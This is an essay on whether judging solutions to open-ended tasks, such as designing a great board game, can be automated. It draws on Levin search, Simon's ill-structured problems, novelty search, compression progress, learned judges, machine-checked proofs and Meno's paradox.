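# Can open-ended evaluation be automated? Judging the quality of solutions when the goal is not fixed

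## Search, evaluation and goals that are not fixed

Open-ended evaluation means judging solutions to tasks that have no fixed test of success, such as choosing a research question or designing a game. Computer programs now produce large numbers of candidate solutions to such tasks. Whether a program can also identify the good ones is a question for computer science and partly for philosophy, since it depends on what makes a solution good.

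Solving a problem involves search and evaluation. Search means producing candidate solutions and choosing among them. Evaluation provides the scores or rankings used to choose, and an evaluator is anything that provides them, whether a person, a program or a trained model.

A task is open-ended when the standard of success does not come with it and people partly work the standard out along the way. Finding the shortest route through ten towns has a fixed goal, because the test of success exists before the search begins. A driver can visit the towns in 3,628,800 different orders, so the search may be long, but evaluating the routes only requires adding up the distances and comparing the totals. In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, used the example of designing a great board game, which is an open-ended task. A great game should be fun, and perhaps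 it should also bring people together, but somebody has to say what fun is and what counts as bringing people together. A designer can write many playable rules in an afternoon, but most of the work is deciding what "great" means.

Many open-ended tasks resemble a task whose results are easier to measure. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, Stuhlmüller's written notes on the talk, contrasts persuading Bob to buy a book with finding a book that will help him, and raising a company's revenue with raising the value it creates for society. It is easy to check whether Bob bought the book, but whether it helped him depends on what he needs most and which kinds of help he prefers. A machine trained on the measurable task could be mistaken for one that does the open-ended task. Stuhlmüller's example is Facebook's news feed, which could optimise the time people spent on the page but not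 the value they got from it.

People who invent games seem to do both jobs, and an experiment gives some idea of how. Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process through the Lens*, studied 484 board games, each by a different participant. Every participant first rated tic-tac-toe and ten other grid games for fun or fairness without playing them, then made up a new game. The researchers modelled the chance that someone submits a game *g* as

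P(g) ∝ P_base(g) · exp(θ · U(g)).

Here P_base(g) measures how likely a person is to propose the game, given the games they have just seen. U(g) is an estimate of how fun the game would be, computed by simulating novices at play. The parameter θ sets how much weight this estimate gets. At θ = 0, people would submit games based only on their resemblance to those they had seen. The model fitted the submitted games better when it included U(g), which suggests that the inventors had imagined some play before settling on their rules. The researchers call the result preliminary, and they had data only on submitted games, not on ones people considered and dropped. They also chose the definition of fun used in U, which scores a game highly if it is balanced, rewarding to think about, and neither too long nor too short. The study therefore supports treating search and evaluation as separate jobs,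 but it does not show where an evaluator's standard comes from.

### Cheap tests, late tests and no test yet

There is a quick test for the route, as there is for software that must pass a set of automatic tests or a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can read. A checker is a procedure that decides correctness by rule in this way. Where there is a checker, the search can be crude, because rejecting each bad candidate takes little computation. A program can throw out a million of them and keep the one that passes.

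Other tasks have a test, but it is slow, expensive or unavailable until later. If the driver wants the fastest route for tomorrow at eight in the morning, the trip can be timed only once it has been driven. Choosing which charities to support is harder because, as Stuhlmüller notes, the outcomes can take ten years or more to arrive and may be difficult to interpret even then. The history of science has longer delays. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the sun, predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred system. An evaluator who scored the two on accuracy alone would have rejected the better idea. Until the outcome is known, the evaluator has to judge the reasoning behind a proposal, which is awkward if the person asking has turned to experts precisely because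 they know more.

The board game belongs to a third case, in which the standard develops during the work. Waiting is not enough to judge the result. We can count the copies sold after five years, but somebody must still decide whether sales are a good measure of a great game.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, distinguish questions that are difficult to compute from questions that are difficult to quantify, which is close to the difference between a late test and a missing one. They asked people and language models about 121 simple board games, most of them new. The expected result of a game under good play is hard to compute, but it is a definite number, and the researchers could estimate it for 78 of the games. They did not define fun, so people and models had to decide which features make a game fun, measure the game on each, and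 combine the measurements. The models did not agree even on the features. Those whose reasoning the researchers could read nearly always considered how challenging a game was, but the share of answers that mentioned balance ranged from under half for one model to 86% for another.

*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for literature search, makes the third case more exact by distinguishing supplied criteria from endogenous ones. A criterion is supplied if the task tells the searcher what qualifies, for instance by giving clues, a list of conditions or a set of candidates to pick from. It is endogenous if the searcher has to form it. A task with supplied criteria gives the searcher more information but can still be hard, since finding the one paper that meets five stated conditions can take a lot of work.

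To build the benchmark, Ding and colleagues took 476 computer-science papers and had a program describe the problem behind each one, leaving out the solution. An AI agent receives the description and searches the literature up to three months before the paper appeared. It then submits a ranked list of at most ten earlier works that might help. Nothing tells it what would help. A problem about making a model cheaper to run could call for one body of literature if the answer is compression and for another if the answer is better caching. The agent must guess, and Ding and colleagues express its appraisal of a paper *d* as an average over its guesses:

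u_t(d) = E_{z∼q_t}[ r(d | B, H_t, z) ].

In this formula, *z* is a possible kind of solution, q_t is the weight that the agent gives to each kind at step *t*, B is the problem description, H_t is the search so far, and *r* is the relevance that the paper would have if *z* were right. The weights also guide the next query, and its results change the weights. A poor early guess therefore leads the agent to misjudge the papers it sees and keeps it from finding others.

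The score compares the list with works that the hidden paper cited and built upon. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for placing the most important works near the top. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.284. It would have scored 0.480 if it had perfectly selected and ordered everything it came across, so the largest loss came from works its searches never returned. It found at least one of the right works for 72.3% of the problems, but at least three for only 32.1% of the problems that had that many. Ding and colleagues do not attribute all of this to the agents' guesses, since poorly worded queries or the search engine itself could produce the same pattern.

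*INSPIRE* is only a partial model of open-ended work. The agent has to form its own criterion, but the people scoring it use a fixed answer, the route that one group of researchers later happened to take. A work that would have led to a different and equally good solution earns nothing. This scoring method also would not work for judging board games, because no later paper will settle which one is great.

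### Judges and what they are measured against

Where no checker exists, the usual substitute is a learned judge, a trained model that serves as an evaluator. Some learned judges are reward models, which training on human preferences has equipped to give an answer a numerical score. Others are LLM judges: large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, that developers prompt or train to grade answers or compare them. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic LLM judge as a function,

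ŷ = J(x, C),

where *x* is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever material comes with it and ŷ is the verdict. C may include a reference answer, which is a known good answer for the judge to compare with *x*. It may also include a rubric, a written list of criteria for the score. A rubric for board games might award points for balance and take them away for dullness. A reference answer is harder to imagine, because a great new game need not resemble any great old one.

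The formula helps trace where a standard comes from. Either somebody has put it into C, or it must already be in J from training. The newer evaluators that the survey describes can also look for evidence before giving a verdict, for example by running a program or consulting a source. This helps with facts missing from C, but not obviously with a missing standard.

Ground truth is the correct verdict, against which researchers compare a judge's verdicts. For the route, it is a sum of distances. For open-ended work, researchers mostly use human verdicts, although You and colleagues note that human annotators disagree. The choice of ground truth can reverse a ranking of judges. When the board-game researchers asked which player would come out ahead, OpenAI's GPT-5 was closer than its predecessor o3 to the mathematically best estimate but further from what people expected. Which model is the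 better judge depends on whether one wants to know how perfect players would fare or what a newcomer would think of the game. The researchers had no mathematical estimate of how fun a game was.

### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

A recent result in mathematics shows how far search can go with a good checker. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small piece of code at its core, applies basic logical axioms to every step and looks for gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers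 have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct, after running several independent checkers on it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, which certifies "both the statement and the proof". A checker can establish that a proof proves a given formal sentence, but not that the sentence expresses Riemann's hypothesis. The verifiers confirmed that too.

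Human referees have failed to verify much smaller proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus long computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the referees could not certify it as a whole after years of work. With a checker, nobody needs to trust the searcher or even follow its reasoning, so the proof is no weaker because Claude can make mistakes or because Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments.

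Another success came in September, when an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the effort took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents in parallel. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI also fully formalized these results in Lean.

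In both cases, however, people had picked the target long before. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Lean's kernel would also accept a correct proof of a dull theorem, and the number of dull theorems is unlimited. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion article, argues that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to mathematical knowledge. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal go further and call solved problems only a proxy for understanding. So a machine can now find some of the hardest proofs and another can check them, but, as with the board game, there is no checker for deciding what is worth pursuing.

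### Three questions and four positions

The question of whether a machine could make such decisions well has three parts. First, can one algorithm both invent board games and pick out the great ones? Second, does evaluation need prior knowledge, meaning any information an evaluator has about good solutions before it examines the candidates, whether built in, inherited or learned? Third, if it does, can a machine learn that knowledge well enough to judge games unlike any it has encountered? The route problem raises none of these difficulties, because a person who has never seen a good route can still add up distances.

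Views on whether open-ended evaluation can be automated fall into roughly four camps. The first holds that a single general algorithm can both search and evaluate without drawing on accumulated experience. The second holds that nothing can recognise a good solution unless it already knows something about what good solutions are like. The third, supporters of learned judges, can accept this but holds that a machine can acquire that knowledge from records of human judgment, such as ratings and comparisons. The fourth doubts that anyone, human or machine, has the standard beforehand, and holds that people discover what is good only by building things, trying them and keeping what proves worth keeping.

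## The view that one general algorithm can search and evaluate

The best support for this view is a theorem about a search procedure that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in the early 1970s. The procedure can solve any problem whose answers are quick to check, without examples or training. Apart from a constant factor, it is as fast as the best possible program for that problem. Other arguments for general algorithms come from the way architects work, simulated robots, data compression and the history of life. The methods behind these arguments are more general than one might expect, but each relies on something outside the method for part of the evaluation.

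### Levin's universal search

Levin's procedure applies to problems of the form "given x, find a y for which g(y) = x", where g is a function that a computer can run quickly. If the problem is to split a large number into two factors, for example, x is the number, y is the pair of factors, and g multiplies them, so running g checks a proposed answer.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how the search works. It runs every possible program side by side and divides the computing time among them, so that a program p with a length of l(p) bits gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total. Whenever a program produces an output, the procedure applies g to it, and the search stops at the first output that passes. If p needs time_p(x) steps to find and check a solution, the whole search takes at most

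2^(l(p)) · time_p(x)

steps.

Suppose a 20-bit program could find and check the factors in 1,000 steps. Levin's procedure gives it one step in every 2^20, or 1,048,576, so the search ends within about 1.05 billion steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about one second, and nobody would need to know beforehand that the program existed. For a 100-bit program, roughly twelve typed characters, the same computer could need forty million billion years. But the multiplier depends only on the program's length, so if p works for every x, the multiplier stays the same however large x becomes. In this sense the procedure is optimal.

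Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, thinks that most people may be too hasty in assuming that the multiplier makes the method useless. Every bit that a programming language wastes doubles the time, so the method needs a language in which good ideas are very short. He suspects that human brains have one. They evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. People also mostly agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome. He admits that this is "just a feeling", and he poses the mathematical version as an open problem, asking whether any algorithm for these tasks is so close to perfect that no other algorithm can outperform it tenfold, even on some infinite set of cases.

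This defence is awkward for anyone who hopes to do without experience, because a language in which good solutions are short already contains information about what good solutions are like. *The New AI*, an overview of universal methods, calls the weights on programs the searcher's "initial bias", which the solutions to earlier problems can adjust.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, calculate what experience is worth. A solver with a checker needs no knowledge to be right eventually, since it could find a proof by going through all possible proofs without ever studying mathematics. Experience makes it faster, and the largest possible gain is

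log speed-up = I(h : D),

where h is the solution, D is the past data and I is the amount of information that they share. Ten shared bits can make the search about a thousand times faster. In the example above, that would bring a billion steps down to a million.

Experience therefore speeds up the search, but the checker still determines which solutions are accepted. This works for factoring, but nobody has a function g that accepts great board games and rejects the rest. Without one, Levin's procedure would still run every program, but it would have no basis for ranking a program that prints playable rules above one that prints "Hello World" (an example from *Algorithmic Information Theory*). Achille and Soatto restrict their results to tasks with a known checker or reward, and leave aside those in which the solver must also learn the reward.

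Hutter found a way to do without the checker. His algorithm searches formal proofs for programs that provably meet a specification within a proven time bound, and runs the one with the lowest bound. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest program of that kind, plus overheads that can be enormous. But somebody still has to write the specification, and Hutter states that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

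A score could replace a specification. For instance, we could tell a universal search to maximise the estimate of fun from the study of invented games described earlier. It would return games that fit the researchers' definition of fun, whether or not that definition is good. It would also be harder to decide when to stop. As Achille and Soatto point out, a solver with a score cannot tell whether it has reached the maximum, so it needs to forecast how much it would gain by searching further.

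### How an architect's problem acquires a test

A solver may be able to build its own test. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that open-ended problems require no special kind of thinking. In his terms, a well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it, while an ill-structured problem lacks some part of its definition.

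Simon doubted that hard problems are ever well-structured in practice. In chess there is a best move in principle, but no player can compute it. A chess program therefore maximises a rough score, and the opponent's replies show whether the score was a good guide. He thought that most problems people face are ill-structured, and that people turn them into well-structured ones before a solver works on them.

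Simon's main example is the design of a house. An architect who does not use a standard plan has no test for a good house and no complete list of the options. The possible materials alone include marble, synthetic rubber, camel hides and ice. The client mentions the size of the family and a rough budget.

The architect then fills in from memory what the client left out. The word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure needs support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, including heating. For the heating, the architect remembers or looks up in a handbook that the rooms should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when the temperature outside falls to five below zero, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. The architect can now test a choice of fuel and heat distribution against these figures.

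A machine for ill-structured design work would have two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, like the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that Simon had helped to write. The other is a retrieval system, which recognises familiar features in the current state of the design and adds requirements and options from a large memory. At any moment the solver works on a well-structured problem, even though the whole job is ill-structured. Simon concluded that the two kinds of problem may differ only in how much knowledge they require, and that AI needed no new kind of mechanism to handle both.

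This is a good argument that the mechanism can be general, but it doesn't support the idea that the mechanism can work without experience, because every test in the example comes from the client, a handbook or the architect's memory. Simon also warns that a solver tends to fit new information into the patterns it already has.

Simon also shows the limits of the retrieved tests. Work on one part of the house can undo earlier work on another, and the architect never applies a requirement that doesn't come to mind. Simon quotes an official's account of how the British navy designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments involved in the final details. When their requirements clashed, officials met and agreed on the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship", though no department had a test for that value. A game designer who remembers that games should be balanced and short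 will face the same problem when a new rule improves the balance but adds an hour of play.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, discuss a similar ability called general-purpose search. This is a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a process can work on part of a problem first instead of comparing complete plans. Someone arranging a meeting for six people can first find an hour when all of them are free, and then look for a room. Temporarily ignoring some constraints gives a rule of thumb for solving the full problem, and this works in many fields. In a maze, for example, one can pretend there are no walls and first try the paths that lead towards the exit.

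Rules of thumb like these depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. Free hours are scarce whatever the meeting is about, so a solver can reuse what it has learned about calendars for new goals. That makes a general searcher plausible. But the goal is one of the inputs, and we judge a plan by comparing its results with that goal.

### Searching for novelty

Heading towards the exit can also trap a searcher. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, designed two mazes with dead ends close to the exit and used artificial evolution to develop small neural networks that steered a simulated robot. The robot had a fixed amount of time, six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the exit. In one version of the experiment, the program bred new networks from those whose robots finished closest to the exit. In the other, which the researchers call novelty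 search, it ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished where few had finished before. The score for a behaviour x was

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)],

where μ_1 to μ_k are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier novelties. A robot's "behaviour" was just its final position. It therefore scored well if it stopped far from its nearest predecessors, even in a useless corner.

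In 39 of 40 runs in the harder maze, novelty search produced a robot that could reach the exit. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and selecting at random in 4. The way out first led away from the exit, so rewarding closeness kept the robots in dead ends and discarded those that had started on the right path. Novelty search and selecting for closeness both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for selecting for closeness. Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

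These results count in favour of a general algorithm. "Reach the exit" was the correct standard for the finished robot but a bad guide during the search, and a simple rule with no information about the exit worked far better. Further experiments by Lehman and Stanley show that this rule relied on the maze being enclosed, which meant that robots had to learn to navigate it to keep reaching new places. When two of the outer walls were removed, novelty search succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, against 2 for the other method, because robots could find endless new places to stop on the open ground outside without learning anything about mazes.

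Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots on opposite sides of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Many other descriptions worked well, including one that recorded 200 positions along the robot's path and one that recorded only which quarter of the maze it ended in. So the description can be very rough, provided that it distinguishes steps towards a solution from dead ends. Someone who does not yet know what a solution looks like may find it hard to tell whether it does. Novelty search also does not score robots on reaching the exit, so the program had to check each robot separately to determine when to stop.

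Board games have no obvious equivalent of the robots' final position. If we described a game by the size of its board and the number of its pieces, the search could keep producing new games just by adding rows, much as the robots could wander off across the open ground. With a better description, the search might produce a varied and surprising collection of games, but someone would still have to choose the great ones.

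### Compression progress

Novelty search rewards every difference that its description can register. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a stricter measure and applies it to science, art, music and even jokes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, holds that data are interesting for as long as an observer is learning to describe them more briefly:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

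D is the data and O(t) is the observer at time t. B, which he calls subjective beauty, is higher when the observer needs fewer bits to store the data. The formula therefore equates interestingness, I, with how fast the observer's description of the data is getting shorter.

An observer storing a thousand-digit string that goes 010101 and so on must store every digit until they notice the pattern, after which they can store "01, five hundred times". The string is interesting while the observer is discovering the pattern and dull afterwards. Schmidhuber's own example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that let people describe falling apples and many other objects with far less data.

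Random noise on a television screen is a good test of any such measure. Each frame is new and unpredictable, so a machine that sought surprise would watch it forever. Schmidhuber's formula gives noise a score of zero, because no observer gets better at compressing it. A dark room also scores zero once the observer has seen how simple it is. Getting both cases right is impressive for a formula that contains nothing about television or art.

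As Schmidhuber says, the formula gives a curious system an objective but leaves the choice of compressor and learning method to the system's builder. Different observers will find different things interesting. He also sets aside rewards that do not come from learning, such as the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day. The formula could explain why people enjoy working out the strategy of a new board game, but it doesn't measure how well the game brings people together, which may also be part of what makes a game great.

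Another difficulty is that compression progress measures what an observer has learned after doing the work, but the observer needs a forecast to decide what to work on next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past progress can provide that forecast, and find that the most important clue is how recent the last breakthrough was.

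The forecast depends on a prior, an assumption about which kinds of data are likely to occur. Under two of the three priors studied, expected progress roughly halves with every bit of complexity added to the observer's model since the last breakthrough. Under the third, which penalises slow computations, the theory predicts almost no further progress. In experiments with more than two billion small programs for three very simple kinds of computer, progress also tended to follow recent progress, though the differences between the priors were smaller in some cases.

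The researchers suggest that as a system matures, it should replace these general priors with priors for particular fields. It would then predict steadier progress from a mathematical proof than from a string full of noise, and the universal formula would be drawing on accumulated experience.

### What evolution proves

It seems that nobody could have given evolution a standard for judging its results. It began with the simplest things that could copy themselves and eventually produced the human mind. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the AI researcher Jeff Clune calls evolution an "existence proof" that a very simple algorithm can generate general intelligence. He argues that computer scientists should look for algorithms that do something similar in much less time.

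The obvious reply is that the environment did the evaluating. Whether thicker fur is an improvement depends on the climate, and animals test it by living through winters. The test is slow, and a great many animals die in it. The genome also accumulates information, since each generation inherits the variants that worked for previous ones. Levin himself describes evolution as having trained our ancestors on old problems, and wonders how people cope with new ones.

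Clune concedes much of this. He writes that evolution had "the correct conditions" and used unfathomable amounts of computation, and he regards creating suitable environments automatically as the hardest part of his programme. Attempts to reproduce evolution on a computer suggest that it is hard. Lehman and Stanley describe Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for the computer's resources. Parasites appeared, followed by programs immune to them, but Tierra and similar worlds eventually stopped producing anything new. Researchers commonly blame the simplicity of these worlds, but Lehman and Stanley took the failures as a reason to reward novelty directly.

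Biologists also disagree about how much selection contributes to evolutionary innovation. Some of those Lehman and Stanley cite, including Stephen Jay Gould, argue that complexity increased mainly through random drift, and that strong selection can even hold it back. If they are right, evolution is a better model for producing candidate solutions than for judging them.

Evolution shows that a process without foresight can build a good evaluator, given a few billion years and a planet for testing. But that evaluator, the human brain, comes with a great deal of inherited information. The example therefore shows one way to acquire prior knowledge from nothing, not that evaluation can work without it.

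To say that a simulated world has "stopped producing anything new", we need some idea of what counts as new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition. A system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

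E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E denotes the average over chance. In other words, something harder to predict is always on its way. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that seeing more of the past always helps. A television full of noise is learnable at first, but it ceases to be novel once the observer has understood its statistics. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, novelty may continue, but the old channels do not help to predict the next one.

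Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand them but might find nothing new. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable, so to the student the system would be open-ended. The researchers mostly have human observers in mind, because they want AI to make things that people value.

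Their definition accounts for interestingness only through the observer's choice of loss ℓ, which determines which errors matter. One person watching a series of new board games might try to predict the winning strategies, while another might try to predict how much the players will laugh. The series could then be open-ended for one person but not the other.

The definition also requires the observer to fix ℓ in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's products, make up others and declare any system open-ended. The precaution is sensible, but it means that only the products can be unforeseen, whereas people working on an open-ended task also revise the standard as they go. Hughes and colleagues give the Go program AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system because its play keeps surprising human experts, who can still learn from it,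 but the rules of Go, which people invented long before, still determine who wins.

### Evolving a measure of interestingness

If nobody knows the right measure of interestingness, perhaps a program can search for that as well. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried this in mathematics in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their program starts with a few concepts and uses fixed rules to build new definitions and conjectures. An automatic prover then tries to settle the conjectures. For example, one rule derives divisibility from multiplication: x divides y if there is a z such that x times z equals y. Most possible combinations are worthless, so the program uses a measure of interestingness to decide which concepts to develop.

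The researchers tested each measure by running the program for 60 seconds at a time and counting how many known concepts and statements it found from a list. The list for number theory had 180 items from an introductory textbook. The list for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements, had 67 items. The program was tested on three tasks: number theory starting from zero, the successor function ("add one") and equality; number theory starting from basic arithmetic; and the finite field.

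For comparison, they had the program choose its steps at random, and they tried simple measures from HR, a theory-formation program from 2000. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to write 64 measures without feedback. To evolve better measures, they had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the most successful ones over 64 rounds. They used two versions of this method, FunSearch and EvoAbstract. EvoAbstract also collects useful pieces of code for later measures. The table gives the average number of listed items found per run.

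| Measure | From zero and successor | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Plain novelty did about as well as random choice. Novelty here depends on how many known concepts have the same examples, so it differs from the measure in the maze experiments. Still, the unwalled maze suggests that it failed because there is always another new definition and most lead to nothing useful. Comprehensibility, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, was the best of the simple measures. The evolved measures beat it on all three tasks, and on two of them the better evolved measure found more than twice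 as many items. Neither version of the evolutionary method was clearly better, because results varied a lot among the four runs of each.

A program can discover a measure that works better than those people wrote by hand. Some of the evolved measures included ideas that HR's designers had not used, such as a bonus for concepts built with a variety of rules. They also had faults. One overrated the concept of equality, and the program filled its theory with redundant statements.

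GPT-4o mini wrote better measures than the larger GPT-4o because it was shown which of its earlier attempts had scored well. A measure scored well when it led the program to mathematics on the lists, which people had already selected. A program that spent its 60 seconds inventing a fruitful new branch of number theory would have scored zero. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the evolved measures were judged only on the production of concepts. Even the best of them led the program to only about 24 of the 180 items in the textbook list.

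## The view that evaluation needs prior knowledge of the solution

The evolved measures of interestingness worked because people had already listed the mathematics worth finding. This fits the view that evaluation needs prior knowledge of the solution. The arguments for that view, which come from a paradox in Plato, a theorem about search and the difficulty of telling which facts matter, support claims of very different strength. Any evaluator has to assume something, but in some clear cases it does not need to know in advance what the solution looks like.

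### Meno's paradox

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates says that he does not know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something he does not know at all. Even if Socrates finds it, Meno asks, "how will you know that this is the thing that you did not know?" (translation quoted in *The geometry in Plato's Meno*, 2021).

1. To find something, you must be able to recognise it when you come across it.
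2. To recognise it, you must already know what it is.
3. If you already know what it is, you have nothing left to find.

If people had to know a solution already in order to evaluate it, nobody could find out anything. The lecture handout *Meno's Paradox* illustrates the link between recognising and knowing with the chiliagon. Someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is cannot say whether a polygon with 1,000 angles is one, or whether a polygon with 1,001 angles is.

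But people who look for something usually have some idea of what it is. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) describes an influential reading by the philosophers Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, in which the paradox concerns someone whose mind is blank about the object and who therefore has no description to identify it. A person who has heard that "chiliagon" comes from the Greek for "thousand" has a description, and can check a shape by counting its angles. A board game designer is somewhere in between, because "a game that people will love" is a description, but it is hard to check a set of rules against it.

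Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought the paradox showed how scientists make discoveries. *more Meno* quotes the passage from his book *The Tacit Dimension* in which he reasons roughly as follows.

1. Either you know what you are looking for or you do not.
2. If you know, there is no problem.
3. If you do not know, you cannot expect to find anything.
4. Yet people have been solving difficult problems for thousands of years.

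Polanyi concluded that we must know some things that we cannot state, and he called this tacit knowledge. Skills were his model for it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. In the same way, he thought, a scientist who sees a good problem has an inkling of how the facts will fit together. *Tacit Knowledge and the Problem of Computer Modelling Cognitive Processes in Science* (Turner, 1989) recounts one of his examples, the followers of Copernicus. For 140 years before Newton, they insisted that the earth really does go round the sun, and that the theory was more than a convenient way to compute the positions of the planets. They could not prove it, but Polanyi credits them with a kind of foreknowledge.

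This example benefits from hindsight. Many scientists have felt just as sure of ideas that turned out to be false, and Polanyi himself writes that a problem is good only if the inkling behind it is true. An evaluator could use such feelings before the result is known only if they were right more often than chance. Perhaps they are in people who know a field well, but someone would have to measure this.

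Polanyi's argument also has a false premise. The philosopher Michael Bradie pointed out in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) that we can know what we are looking for and still have a problem. His counterexample was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who hopes to refute it is looking for an even number that is not such a sum, and can test any candidate by subtracting each smaller prime in turn. For 28, subtracting 2 and 3 leaves 26 and 25, which are not prime, but subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is prime, so 28 does not refute the conjecture.

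Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed with Bradie and tried to explain why the counterexample works. A solver needs a procedure that generates candidates and another that tests them, and one can write both without having a solution.

We can test a possible solution to the equation x³ + x = 1,740 by cubing the number, adding the number itself and comparing the result with 1,740. Trying 10 gives 1,010, which is too small, 15 gives 3,390, which is too large, and 12 gives 1,740. Someone who did not know the answer could therefore recognise it, and the failed guesses show whether to try a larger or smaller number. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon had already explained such cases by distinguishing two ways of describing a solution. We pose a problem by describing the state we want, here a number that gives 1,740, and solve it by finding a process that leads to that state. The description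 of the state lets us recognise an answer that is new to us, so we don't need Plato's claim that learning is remembering.

This fully answers Meno when someone has stated a test. For the equation, the test is to compute x³ + x and compare the result with 1,740. A designer who wants an x such that "x is a great game" has nothing to compute. The designer could make up a test, such as whether at least ninety of a hundred strangers who play the game ask to play again. Nobody needs to imagine the winning game to write this test, so Simon's reply still applies. But the strangers are now the evaluators, and we can ask Meno's question about them. The designer also had to decide that wanting to play again makes a game great. In Simon's later account of ill-structured problems, the solver retrieves tests from memory, so the choice of test relies on prior knowledge.

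Plato's own example shows that a test can itself need judging. Socrates asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square must be to double its area, and the boy says twice as long. A square with sides of 2 has an area of 4, so the boy needs an area of 8, but doubling the sides to 4 gives 16. He sees the mistake when Socrates takes him through the multiplication.

Turner doubts that the boy had a test, because the boy would then have rejected his first answer without help. The boy could multiply and notice that two numbers differed. Socrates combined these abilities into a way of testing answers about squares, and the boy accepted it as valid. That acceptance was also an evaluation, and the boy had no obvious test for it. A programmer might imitate it with a program that favors familiar patterns. Turner argues that many quite different programs would imitate the boy equally well,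 so it is hard to say what he knew.

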